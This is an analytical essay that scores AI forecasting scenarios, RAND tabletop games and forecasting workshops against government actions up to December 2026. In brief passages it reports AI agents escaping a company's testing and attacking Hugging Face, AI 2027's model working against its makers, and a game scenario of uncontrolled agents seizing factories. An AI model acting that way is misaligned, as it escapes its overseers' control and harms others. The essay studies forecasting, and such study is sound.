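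In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which the United States restricted chip exports to China in mid-2024, nearly three years later. He was right about the type of response but well off on the timing, since the United States imposed restrictions in October 2022, after 14 months.

Comparison with a baseline also reduces the credit due for predicting the type of response. In 2015 the United States had stopped Intel from selling processors for Chinese supercomputers, and in 2020 it had cut the Chinese firm Huawei off from chips made anywhere with American technology. A forecaster who assumed that Washington would extend this practice would have come close to the same claim. The claim was still a better guess than most people would have made in 2021, when few outside the field connected chips with AI policy.

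The post is otherwise known for its technical predictions. It described chatbots, models that reason step by step and training runs costing $100 million, all before ChatGPT existed. Another of its claims about society, that AI-generated propaganda would rise, had not come true by April 2025, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*. The technical claims surprised insiders less than outsiders. Kokotajlo has recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the post seemed about right. He was therefore skilled at reporting what informed people expected, but that is little evidence of whether he can foresee what ministers will do.

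### What happens before 2027 in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. The table covers the main text up to the end of 2026, using the copy that Manuel, an Effective Altruism Forum user, reposted with a co-author's permission. A full match means that the kind of institution in the scenario took the kind of action described, whatever the date. As with the older scenarios, one judge who knew the outcomes assigned the scores.

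| Claim | Date in the story | What had happened by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company assures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests | Late 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic had let a US government institute test their models since 2024 | Full |
| It works to protect its models from criminals but is far from able to stop states | Early 2026 | Anthropic announced security of roughly this kind in May 2025 | Full |
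| American export controls leave China short of chips, and it smuggles some in | Mid-2026 | Washington loosened the controls in 2025 and tightened them in November 2026; allegations of smuggling continued | Partial |
| China's leader starts to nationalise AI research and makes companies share information | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it | None |
| Over 80 per cent of China's new AI chips go to one zone at a nuclear power plant | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it; American licences named separate buyers such as Tencent and Alibaba | None |
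| Chinese officials discuss blockading Taiwan, and spies plan to steal OpenBrain's model | Mid-2026 | Nobody outside can check | Cannot tell |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | No march of this size seems to have taken place | None |
| The Defense Department quietly starts to contract the leading company directly | Late 2026 | It publicly gave OpenAI a contract in June 2025, and three rivals contracts in July | Full |

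Of the seven claims that can be checked, three fully match the record, one partly matches and three do not match. The full matches required little foresight. Companies were already making the assurances in April 2025, and Anthropic had published plans for the security measures. The contract was new, but OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024.

A forecaster who wrote in April 2025 that existing practices and plans would continue would have scored five and a half out of seven, compared with the scenario's three and a half. This forecaster would have been right about the assurances, the security, the two Chinese projects and the absence of a march, half right about chips, and wrong only about the defence contract. The comparison is a little harsh, because a forecast that nothing unusual will happen is usually safe and seldom helps anyone prepare. But the scenario's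 boldest claims for 2026 were about China, so those were the ones that could have shown foresight.

AI 2027 called its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest because it extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. That method cannot predict a decision by the Chinese leadership.

Opposition to AI grew in 2026, but people expressed it mostly by voting. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and adds that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The protest march in the scenario is at best a weak match for this public anger, because its only stated cause is fear of losing jobs, while much of the real opposition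 concerned electricity bills and land.

The scenario was partly right about why officials would start to take AI seriously, which is the hardest of the four things to get right. In the scenario, they do so in February 2027, when they see how well a new model can hack. Hacking did push AI up the agenda in Washington and Brussels in 2026, several months earlier than in the scenario, but mainly because companies had lost control of their own agents, not because officials wanted a weapon.

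### The decisions missing from the story

The procedure set out earlier also includes checking which of the period's main decisions a scenario left out. Ten decisions stand out. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules and banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. The US federal government licensed the H200 chip, acted against rented chips, signed the accord and agreed on an incident channel with China.

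None of the ten items appears in the part of *AI 2027*'s main text set before 2027. In that part, no parliament passes a law, no regulator makes an inquiry and no American state acts. The person who drew up the list had read the scenario, which breaks the rule proposed earlier, but swapping a few items would hardly change the count.

Part of the explanation is that *AI 2027* is about a race between two countries, so Europe and the states have no role in it. Another part is that it overestimated the lead of one company, which led to errors about policy. *AI 2027* put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, which allows the government to deal with one firm in private. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real gap between the top American companies at more like zero to two months. A government that faces several equal companies can't simply hire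 the leader, and the accord of September 2026 had six signatories.

In the story, government oversight begins in October 2027, after a leaked memo shows that OpenBrain's newest model is working against its makers. Officials then join the company's managers on a committee. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), a scorecard from February, rated this claim "earlier but weaker", since California's law had already taken effect. It judged public alarm to be more than a year behind the story because no major incident had caught people's attention, and it warned that one "could pull the scenario's Oct 2027 crisis into 2026". Five months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An unsigned scorecard is a weak source, and its warning was one remark among many, but its verdict on public alarm shows how quickly a grade on governance can go out of date.

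In a smaller detail of the story, OpenBrain briefs the US AI Safety Institute in February 2027. The real institute lost that name within months of the story's publication. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that the government has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of its own scenario early in 2026. It found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. It usefully published the grades and a spreadsheet of the predictions, but people have since quoted the 65 per cent as a grade for the whole scenario, when it covers only the pace of progress on quantitative measures in 2025.

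A pace multiplier is the actual change over a period divided by the change the scenario predicted. If a scenario predicts that the largest training run will grow fourfold in a year (two doublings) and it grows by a factor of 2.5 (about 1.3 doublings), the multiplier is about 0.66. For a milestone, the tester can compare times instead. *AI 2027* has the leading company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, so on a simple count its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

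Other measures gave very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can complete reliably grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

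The assessment combined 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power, into one number. It averaged within categories before averaging across them, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 directly would have given a mean of 75 per cent or a median of 84. Averaging by category was reasonable, since the seven predictions about chips and data centres partly measure the same thing, but it lowered the result by up to 20 points or so.

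None of the quantitative results in the review of AI 2027 concerns a government. The review also covers the scenario's qualitative text sentence by sentence, but it does not grade the few words about government. The passage it quotes includes OpenBrain's assurance to the government that its model will refuse malicious requests. The comment on that passage discusses how good AI has become at hacking and whether it could help build biological weapons, but not whether any company gave such an assurance or any official believed it.

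The authors used the multiplier to extend the rest of their timeline. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, 21 months become 32, so the period starts in December 2027 and ends in mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which shifted the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

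Stretching the scenario's timeline makes sense for computing power, which grows along a fairly smooth curve as companies build data centres, so a lag today helps predict when it will reach a given level. Laws don't follow such a curve. The scenario had the defence contract coming about 19 months after publication, but it came after two, so the government moved at nine or ten times the predicted pace. The scenario places oversight of the leading company 30 months after publication, which would mean early 2029 at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but six companies had already agreed to outside auditors by December 2026.

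The method gives a testable date for China. Nationalisation starts about 14 or 15 months into the scenario. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace it should begin in about February 2027, and at 75 per cent it should have begun in about November 2026. If it has not happened by the end of 2027, the authors could still say that China is running late, because they can always lower the multiplier to fit an event that hasn't happened. A multiplier also can't describe policy that reverses. American chip controls loosened in 2025 and tightened in 2026, so their average pace over the two years would mean very little. Probability forecasts would suit such claims better.

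### *Situational Awareness* and the government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by about 2027. Most of its major claims are about computing power, investment and what models can do. Its main claim about government is that the United States will find it impossible to leave superintelligence to private companies and will have some form of official project, comparable to the Manhattan Project, by 2027 or 2028.

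| Claim | Evidence by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Washington becomes alarmed about AI around 2026 or 2027 | Three serious bills, a White House task force and many hearings | Full |
| National-security agencies become heavily involved | Defence contracts, and a call from the NSA for urgent upgrades to cryptography after AI companies disclosed new findings | Partial |
| Leading companies agree to merge into one national effort | Six companies signed the accord but remain competitors | None so far |
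| The government has its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | No such project, and the deadline hasn't passed | Open |

The prediction of alarm in Washington was the most clearly correct of the four claims, and its timing was good. It was also the vaguest, and a careful reader of the news in 2024 might have expected it. Washington's response so far looks different from the predicted government laboratory that absorbs the companies. The accord leaves companies in charge and asks them to hire auditors. The bills would create a regulator with power to stop a release by any of six companies, but would not merge them into a government laboratory. Hashim and colleagues write that the licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

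Aschenbrenner's open claim about a government AI project needs a scoring rule now, before the outcome is known. In November 2025, for example, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI for scientific research, and his order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. A generous judge in 2028 could count this as the project Aschenbrenner had in mind. A stricter rule would count a full match only if the federal government directs or mostly pays for the training of the country's most capable model, which would make the Genesis Mission a partial match at best.

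One of his failed predictions bears on his reason for expecting the project. He thought that open models, which anyone can download, would fade, and that American companies' secrets would become a lasting advantage for the state to guard. By mid-2026 Chinese open models such as DeepSeek V4 were perhaps three to six months behind the best closed ones and much cheaper. If a rival state can download something nearly as good within months, locking up the best model delays its access to the capability but doesn't prevent it. A defender can answer that the very best models are still closed, that a few months may be decisive, and that investors are clearly betting on the closed companies. The disagreement depends on how large a lead must be before a government would nationalise an industry to protect it, and the essay doesn't give a figure.

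### The British and European sets

A set of scenarios should cover more possible futures than a single storyline. The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 around the time of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. In one, highly autonomous open models cause accidents and help criminals. In another, AI disrupts the workforce and people turn against it. A third is a "Wild West" of many moderately capable tools. In a fourth, one company's powerful system spreads through society while doubts about its safety remain. In the last, AI falls short of expectations. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five more, including an arms race, a diplomatic settlement and a plateau in AI's progress.

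The ten storylines cover a wide range of technological outcomes, from AI that disappoints to AI that takes off. Most would need only small changes to include autonomous agents attacking a website, though the British scenarios place the danger in models that anyone can download, while the agents of July 2026 were running inside companies' own tests.

The storylines cover governance less thoroughly. None of the ten is mainly about developers who halt their own training, an unenforceable pact with external auditors, or voters who block data centres by ballot. Nor does any depend on the legal question that now matters most in Brussels, which is whether the AI Act covers a model that is not yet on the market. Lawyers quoted by Punto Informatico think it doesn't. A Commission official says it applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Players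 in a tabletop game about an escaped model could have found this gap years ago, because the text of the law was public.

The British scenarios had a fair reason to leave out policy responses. They were written so that officials could test policies against them, and including the policies would have made them less useful for that. But this also means they can't be credited with covering the policy responses of 2026.

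Separate stories also create the problem that Bacon called silos. The arms race and the diplomatic settlement are different futures in the Brussels set, but a reader watching for either one would have found good evidence of it within eight days in November 2026. The Commerce Department issued its rule against rented chips on the 16th, the two presidents met to discuss AI safety on the 18th and 19th, and the department blacklisted Megaspeed on the 23rd.

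### Critics and the authors' answers

Most critics of *AI 2027* have objected to how fast it expects AI to advance. Gary Marcus doesn't expect artificial general intelligence anywhere near 2027. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* cites criticism by Steve Newman, who invoked Amdahl's law against the predicted 250-fold acceleration of AI research. Under this law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI did 90 per cent of research work instantly and people did the other 10 per cent at the old speed, research would go only ten times faster.

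The AI 2027 team's main defense of its dates is that it never offered them as a median estimate. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked readers to treat the story as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four out of five possible futures would be slower. He said 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, though not his median, and that other members of the team expected it later. The scenario itself allows for development in 2027 to be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. These caveats are honest, but they also make the scenario hard to refute, because the team can say it allowed for events moving at a third of the pace.

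A government can respond to AI only as fast as its slowest steps allow, and on this point *AI 2027* is more useful than its scores suggest. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passes. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives only about nine months after an AI that codes better than any person. If development were that fast, those measures would take effect after the events they were meant to prevent. Hashim and colleagues also think 18 months is too long. Lawmakers can see that the delay is a weakness by comparing the two periods, even if they doubt the 2027 date.

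Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different objection, arguing that defences would improve along with the means of attack. The unsigned scorecard replied that, contrary to critics who expect delays, dangerous behaviour by models had arrived early and only society's response was late. That was a fair reading in February 2026, but by December regulators had begun to respond, and it is now harder to say which of the two is moving more slowly.

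### Readers in power

These scenarios reached people who make policy, so a later match between scenario and policy will be harder to interpret. By February 2026 nearly a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario, whether the government could pause AI development if it had to. Vance answered that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. The race between the two countries in *AI 2027* was meant as a warning, but Vance took it as a reason to doubt that America could slow down.

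Aschenbrenner's essay appeared in June 2024. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The idea was circulating widely, so the timing doesn't prove that the essay caused the recommendation. But if the government starts such a project in 2028, Aschenbrenner may have helped bring it about.

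Companies read scenarios too. According to Alexander, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team a year after he published *What 2026 Looks Like*. The British scenarios reached officials because a government office wrote them for that audience.

People close to the White House had read *AI 2027*, but the decisions of 2025 and 2026 look little like what it describes for those years. The best candidate for a future effect is the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, the step that sets off the intelligence explosion in the scenario. The bill's drafters may have got the idea from *AI 2027*, from AI companies' own warnings or from the events of the summer. If Congress passes the bill, someone should ask them which it was before crediting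 the scenario with a correct prediction.

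## AI tabletop games and forecasts of government action

A storyline such as *AI 2027* contains its authors' guesses about what governments will do. In a tabletop game, the organisers put that question to other people, some of whom have held the relevant government jobs. According to RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games*, one of the institute's centres has run hundreds of sessions. Other researchers leave out the story and ask forecasters and policy experts how likely a particular decision is. Games can show how officials would reason in a crisis but seldom produce testable predictions, which forecasts do, though they explain much less.

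### One session from briefing to debrief

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of one game that RAND held over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who needed no preparation. They played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads who advise the US president on national security. Each player was supposed to defend their department's or agency's interests without imitating any real official. The facilitator played the national security adviser and chaired the meeting.

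In the first turn, an expert briefed the players on a cyberattack that had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players questioned the expert, discussed options that their imaginary staffs had drawn up, and agreed on what to recommend to the president.

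The second turn was set a week later. The attackers turned out to be AI agents that nobody controlled, which had spread through computer networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. The players made new recommendations and then reviewed their earlier ones. In some sessions, the facilitator also asked what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the second was the same whatever the players recommended in the first, and the facilitator didn't have to judge whether their plans worked. That makes the session more like a committee meeting about a fictional scenario than a game. Every group faces the same situation, which lets RAND compare them, but a group that recommends shutting down half the country's power systems never finds out what that would have done.

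The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, perhaps including steps to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If the attackers were terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare for all three, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

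A notetaker recorded each discussion, and RAND analysts who had watched the sessions later compared the notes. Their report mostly lists issues the players raised and capabilities they wished for, with less about what each group decided. RAND made small changes to the scenario over the four sessions, and the groups differed a great deal. Nine of the 12 players in the third session were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials.

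### Intelligence Rising

In other games, the players' choices do shape events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers developed between 2017 and 2019. Players form four teams with government and corporate interests. The teams choose their moves secretly and at the same time, so a team that has promised to slow down can race ahead in the same turn without the others knowing. The facilitator then decides what happens.

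Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified twelve recurring themes in tabletop game sessions held from September 2020 to July 2024. Teams often reached international agreements, but some broke them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and sudden crises changed the course of play. Racing to develop AI made the game world less stable, but the facilitators saw no team choose to delay deploying its AI.

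The events of 2026 resemble some of these themes. China and the United States agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a sudden hacking crisis changed the debate in Washington and Brussels. But agreements and crises accompany most dangerous technologies, so a forecaster who had never played the game could have expected both. The most specific theme matched events less well, because no team's behaviour would have led anyone to expect OpenAI's training pause or its shelved release. A defender of the game could reply that the company held back only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that a short pause is a smaller sacrifice than the delays the teams refused.

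The evidence for the themes is also limited, because it consists of three facilitators' recollections, with written forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The first sessions took place two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the facilitators, looking back from 2024, may well remember best the moments that later seemed important.

Facilitators' rulings can also bias the results. A facilitator who believes that AI races are dangerous may rule that racing teams suffer accidents, and then observe that races in the game tend to end badly. The games therefore provide stronger evidence about players' own choices, such as signing a treaty, breaking it or refusing to delay, than about whether racing causes disasters. If several facilitators ran the same game and treaties broke down equally often under each, their rulings would be an unlikely cause.

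### RAND's larger series

RAND has also reported on several larger groups of games in its Infinite Potential series, which includes the Robot Insurgency game. Its report on loss of control draws on 26 games with five scenarios, including a surprise cyberattack and an energy crisis on the Korean Peninsula. RAND also drew on 17 games that took place in Europe or had European scenarios to examine what Europe would need to cope with harmful effects of AI.

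RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, first with propaganda and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the Principals Committee. They struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond, and thought that state officials might be the first to face the campaign and might lack clear communication with Washington.

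According to the report, the players also found that hostile propaganda works because its audience already distrusts the government and AI companies. That may be true, but the game couldn't test it because nobody played the audience, so the finding is an opinion that the players already held or formed during the discussion. The real opposition to data centres in 2026 had domestic causes that would have existed without any Chinese campaign.

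RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games with former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment benefits could help them. They also worried that income tax would bring in less money just as the government needed more, and that a few AI companies could grow powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and had people check the result. This saves time, but a tool that looks for common themes may hide disagreements between groups.

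Adding these numbers together would probably count some sessions twice, because the Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both RAND's loss-of-control report and its economic one, and the reports' dates overlap. Each report also combines different scenarios. Twenty-six games across five scenarios average about five games per scenario.

RAND's researchers in Europe also held three sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the ministers' own government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable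 model that anyone could download, so pressure on the first company no longer helped.

### Games before the breach, reports before and after

A report written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may give more space to anything the players had said about such an attack, so the dates of both the games and the reports matter.

| Games | Number | Held | Report published |
|---|---|---|---|
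| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
| Officials in three European countries | 3 | By June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2026, some time after the last game |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | 2026, some time after the last game |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Between April and mid-October 2026 |
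| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Between May and mid-November 2026 |

Every game in the table ended before the breach, so the players can't have been reacting to it. The first two reports also appeared before it. The exact dates of the other four are uncertain, and analysts who chose their main themes in August would have known which ones had become topical. RAND could remove the doubt by releasing the notes with proof of when its staff wrote them. Its notetakers for the Societal Warfare and economic games already used a standard template, so the notes would be easy to compare.

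### What players wanted and what governments did

The Robot Insurgency report and the European report both preceded the breach, so their wish lists can be compared with what followed.

| What players wanted | The position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A fast way to find out who is behind an AI attack | OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents were responsible |
| Government experts who can examine AI models quickly | The EU gained the power to evaluate models in August, while the American accord relies on auditors whom the companies hire |
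| The ability to shut down selected systems | The European Commission can restrict or recall AI models, but this power doesn't cover robots or power plants in general |
| Agreed thresholds for when an incident becomes a crisis | China and the United States agreed on an incident channel, but not publicly on what counts as an incident |
| A regular flow of information from developers to governments | California has required reports of critical incidents since January, and the Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August |

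Governments moved towards several of the measures players wanted, but there is little reason to credit the games. The EU's powers come from a 2024 law that set their starting date. The measures are also broad, since officials tend to ask for better information, more expertise and closer coordination after any exercise. HHS's players had asked for much the same after Crimson Contagion. Players also wanted a response plan ready before the crisis, but a government with one would probably keep it secret.

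The European players came closest to describing the real problem. They found that the government had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share, and Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner, made much the same complaint in the autumn. The players were right, but this arrangement already existed in 2025. The Robot Insurgency scenario was further from events. In it, agents of unknown origin attacked power and water systems. The agents of July 2026 attacked a website and came from a company's own test, and no one in the game had played the company.

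A comparison like this doesn't test the players' foresight, because RAND asked them what the government should do, and officials may recommend a step they expect their government to reject. Green's role-play studies also provide little evidence here. His players had opponents with different interests, such as a union and an employer, while everyone in a Principals Committee game works for the same president. Intelligence Rising has rival teams, so it is closer to what Green tested.

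### A forecast that can be scored

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the probability of a more precise version of Aschenbrenner's claim that the US government would have its own AGI project. The participants researched the question, made private estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. The organisers averaged the final estimates and didn't require a consensus.

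Much of the work went into defining the event. The workshop used the term AIR-10 for an AI that would make teams working on better algorithms ten times faster. In principle, somebody could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022 and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the work without knowing which team did it. In practice, a panel of experts would probably have to decide whether a system qualifies. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop the system's development and acquires the finished system.

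The participants gave an average probability of 34 per cent that a government-led project will build the first AIR-10, assuming it is built in the United States by 2035. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40. The average participant's 90 per cent range ran from 11 to 61 per cent.

They also estimated how a government-led project might come about. They gave 14 per cent to a consortium of laboratories under government leadership, 9 to a single private contractor, 4 to a government laboratory, 4 to the nationalisation of a company and 3 to legal compulsion. These total 34 per cent, and the remaining 66 went to private development. The forecast resembles a scenario set that covers every outcome, but it also assigns probabilities, so whichever outcome occurs will count for or against it.

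Brier scores, where lower is better, show how an outcome would affect each forecast.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if the government leads | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy experts | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| All participants | 34% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Professional forecasters | 28% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus | 13% | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The comparison is rough because the question on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was about "transformative AI". If Aschenbrenner's confident claim means a 90 per cent probability, he would score 0.01 if the government leads and 0.81 if it doesn't.

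A single outcome can refute a near-certain forecast, but it can't show which group in the workshop forecast better. The experts' average forecast that the government would lead was 40 per cent, and the forecasters' was 28 per cent. If the government does lead, that favours the experts by only 1.4 to 1, and if it doesn't, that favours the forecasters by 1.2 to 1. With the same gap on every question, it would take about 90 independent questions before the evidence typically favoured the better group by 20 to 1. Averages from five or six people could also differ by 12 points by chance.

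The definition is more useful than the number because it settles in advance what a judge in 2035 might otherwise argue about. The workshop's report gives the example of a White House that receives daily reports on a company's training run and can stop it for safety reasons. That wouldn't count, because the government doesn't acquire the model. A law that let the government block dangerous models therefore wouldn't count, and neither would Trump's accord.

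The participants also received data on 35 past American innovations. Governments led 78 per cent of the megaprojects, 63 per cent of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57 per cent of the technologies with both military and civilian uses, 40 per cent of the general-purpose technologies and 23 per cent of the past advances in AI. The base rate therefore depends on whether someone thinks of AIR-10 as a megaproject or as another AI system. Three hours of discussion changed little, since the participants' first estimates closely predicted their final ones (an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). They may have weighed the evidence well beforehand, but people who started from different comparisons apparently kept to them.

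A game's result can't be checked against real events in the same way. If players nationalise the leading AI company after an imagined attack, they have stated no probability or deadline. If the real government doesn't nationalise anything, the organisers can say that the attack never happened. The workshop's forecast also lapses if nobody in the United States builds AIR-10 by 2035, but that condition is written into it.

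### Resolved forecasts

The most useful evidence on accuracy comes from forecasts whose outcomes are known. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in AI during 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They did well on technical tests, although they underestimated the score on a test of hacking skill by 20 points. Their median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7. They expected the leading companies' combined annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached about $30 billion.

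The survey questions closest to governance were about a company's decisions. OpenAI rated the danger of its models in four areas, and respondents estimated the chance that it would raise each rating.

| Area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
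| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than guessing 50 per cent every time. Three linked questions about one company are far too few to draw a conclusion from. The fourth row shows that an institution can abolish the thing people are forecasting, a problem benchmark forecasts rarely have.

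The respondents also overestimated the public reaction. They forecast that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure rose from about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Sleepwalk bias would have led them to underestimate the reaction, but most people in 2025 could not yet see the danger these forecasters had in mind.

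The survey had no questions about laws, summits or export controls, and such questions need careful wording. "Will the United States let China buy H200 chips by May 2026?" is ambiguous, because by then the Commerce Department had approved large sales but no chips had shipped. Official timetables can also mislead forecasters. In early 2025, a forecaster could have given a very high probability to the AI Act's high-risk rules applying from August 2026, as the law stated, but the EU later postponed them.

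### Triggers

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review from April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues propose combining forecasts with scenarios. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and people directed, checked and revised it. The review finds that forecasters of advanced AI lack past forecasts with known outcomes to learn from. It also finds that officials have often ignored forecasts, partly because a 20 per cent chance of some event doesn't show whether a particular decision would make it more or less likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasts that compare the chance of an event under one policy with its chance under another.

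They also want plans to contain triggers, which are observable events that oblige officials to reconsider. Two examples are an AI system completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assumed slow progress. The first is fairly easy to check, but the second depends on figures that only AI companies have. A government using it would again depend on developers for information, which the review acknowledges they may be reluctant to share.

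Both examples are about what AI can do. A test of whether scenarios anticipate government action would also need triggers about institutions, such as a regulator making its first formal request for information or a parliamentary committee setting a date for a vote. These are easy to date, but, as with Kuchins's signposts, they only help if they distinguish one scenario from the others. A draft licensing scheme for AI in power networks would do that, but a public inquiry would not, because one could follow a blackout in any of the scenarios. If scenario writers gave each trigger a probability in each scenario, testers could score these forecasts long before anyone knows the final outcome.

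### How to make a game testable

Testing whether a game anticipates government decisions requires a question whose answer can be checked. Before the session, the organisers could list possible responses to the crisis, as Green did, and set a rule for assigning any real response to one of them. Each player would then privately write down what they think the government should do and what they expect it to do. They would do this before and after the discussion, which would also show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

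Organisers should record players' assumptions. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players' advice depended on how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much time they thought they had. Two groups with the same view of how governments behave may choose different responses only because they disagree about the technology.

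A pattern that recurs when a game is repeated with different groups is less likely to be an accident of one group. If all four groups in a series choose the same response, the share of similar groups that would choose it could still plausibly be as low as 47 per cent, since at that share four groups would all choose it about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴). With ten out of ten, that lower limit rises to 74 per cent, and with 26 out of 26, to 89 per cent. RAND has the capacity for such repetition. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its game about an AI-designed virus alone ran ten times, with 119 participants. But the scenario has to stay the same each time, and repetition can't correct an error that all the players share, as would happen if former officials all overrated how fast Congress acts.

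The organisers then need a record that nobody can change after the event. If they published it immediately, governments might act on it, and officials might be less frank if they knew their answers would soon be public. The organisers can avoid both problems by running the finished document through a program that produces a short string of characters, or fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters even a comma. They publish the fingerprint straight away and the document on a fixed later date, so anyone can check that the two match.

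However, sealing a record doesn't prevent selective publication. An institute with forty sealed documents could open only the two whose forecasts came true. To prevent this, it would have to register every session in advance and open every record on the promised date. This matters for a programme that has run hundreds of games, because the six reports in the table cover at most 83 games.

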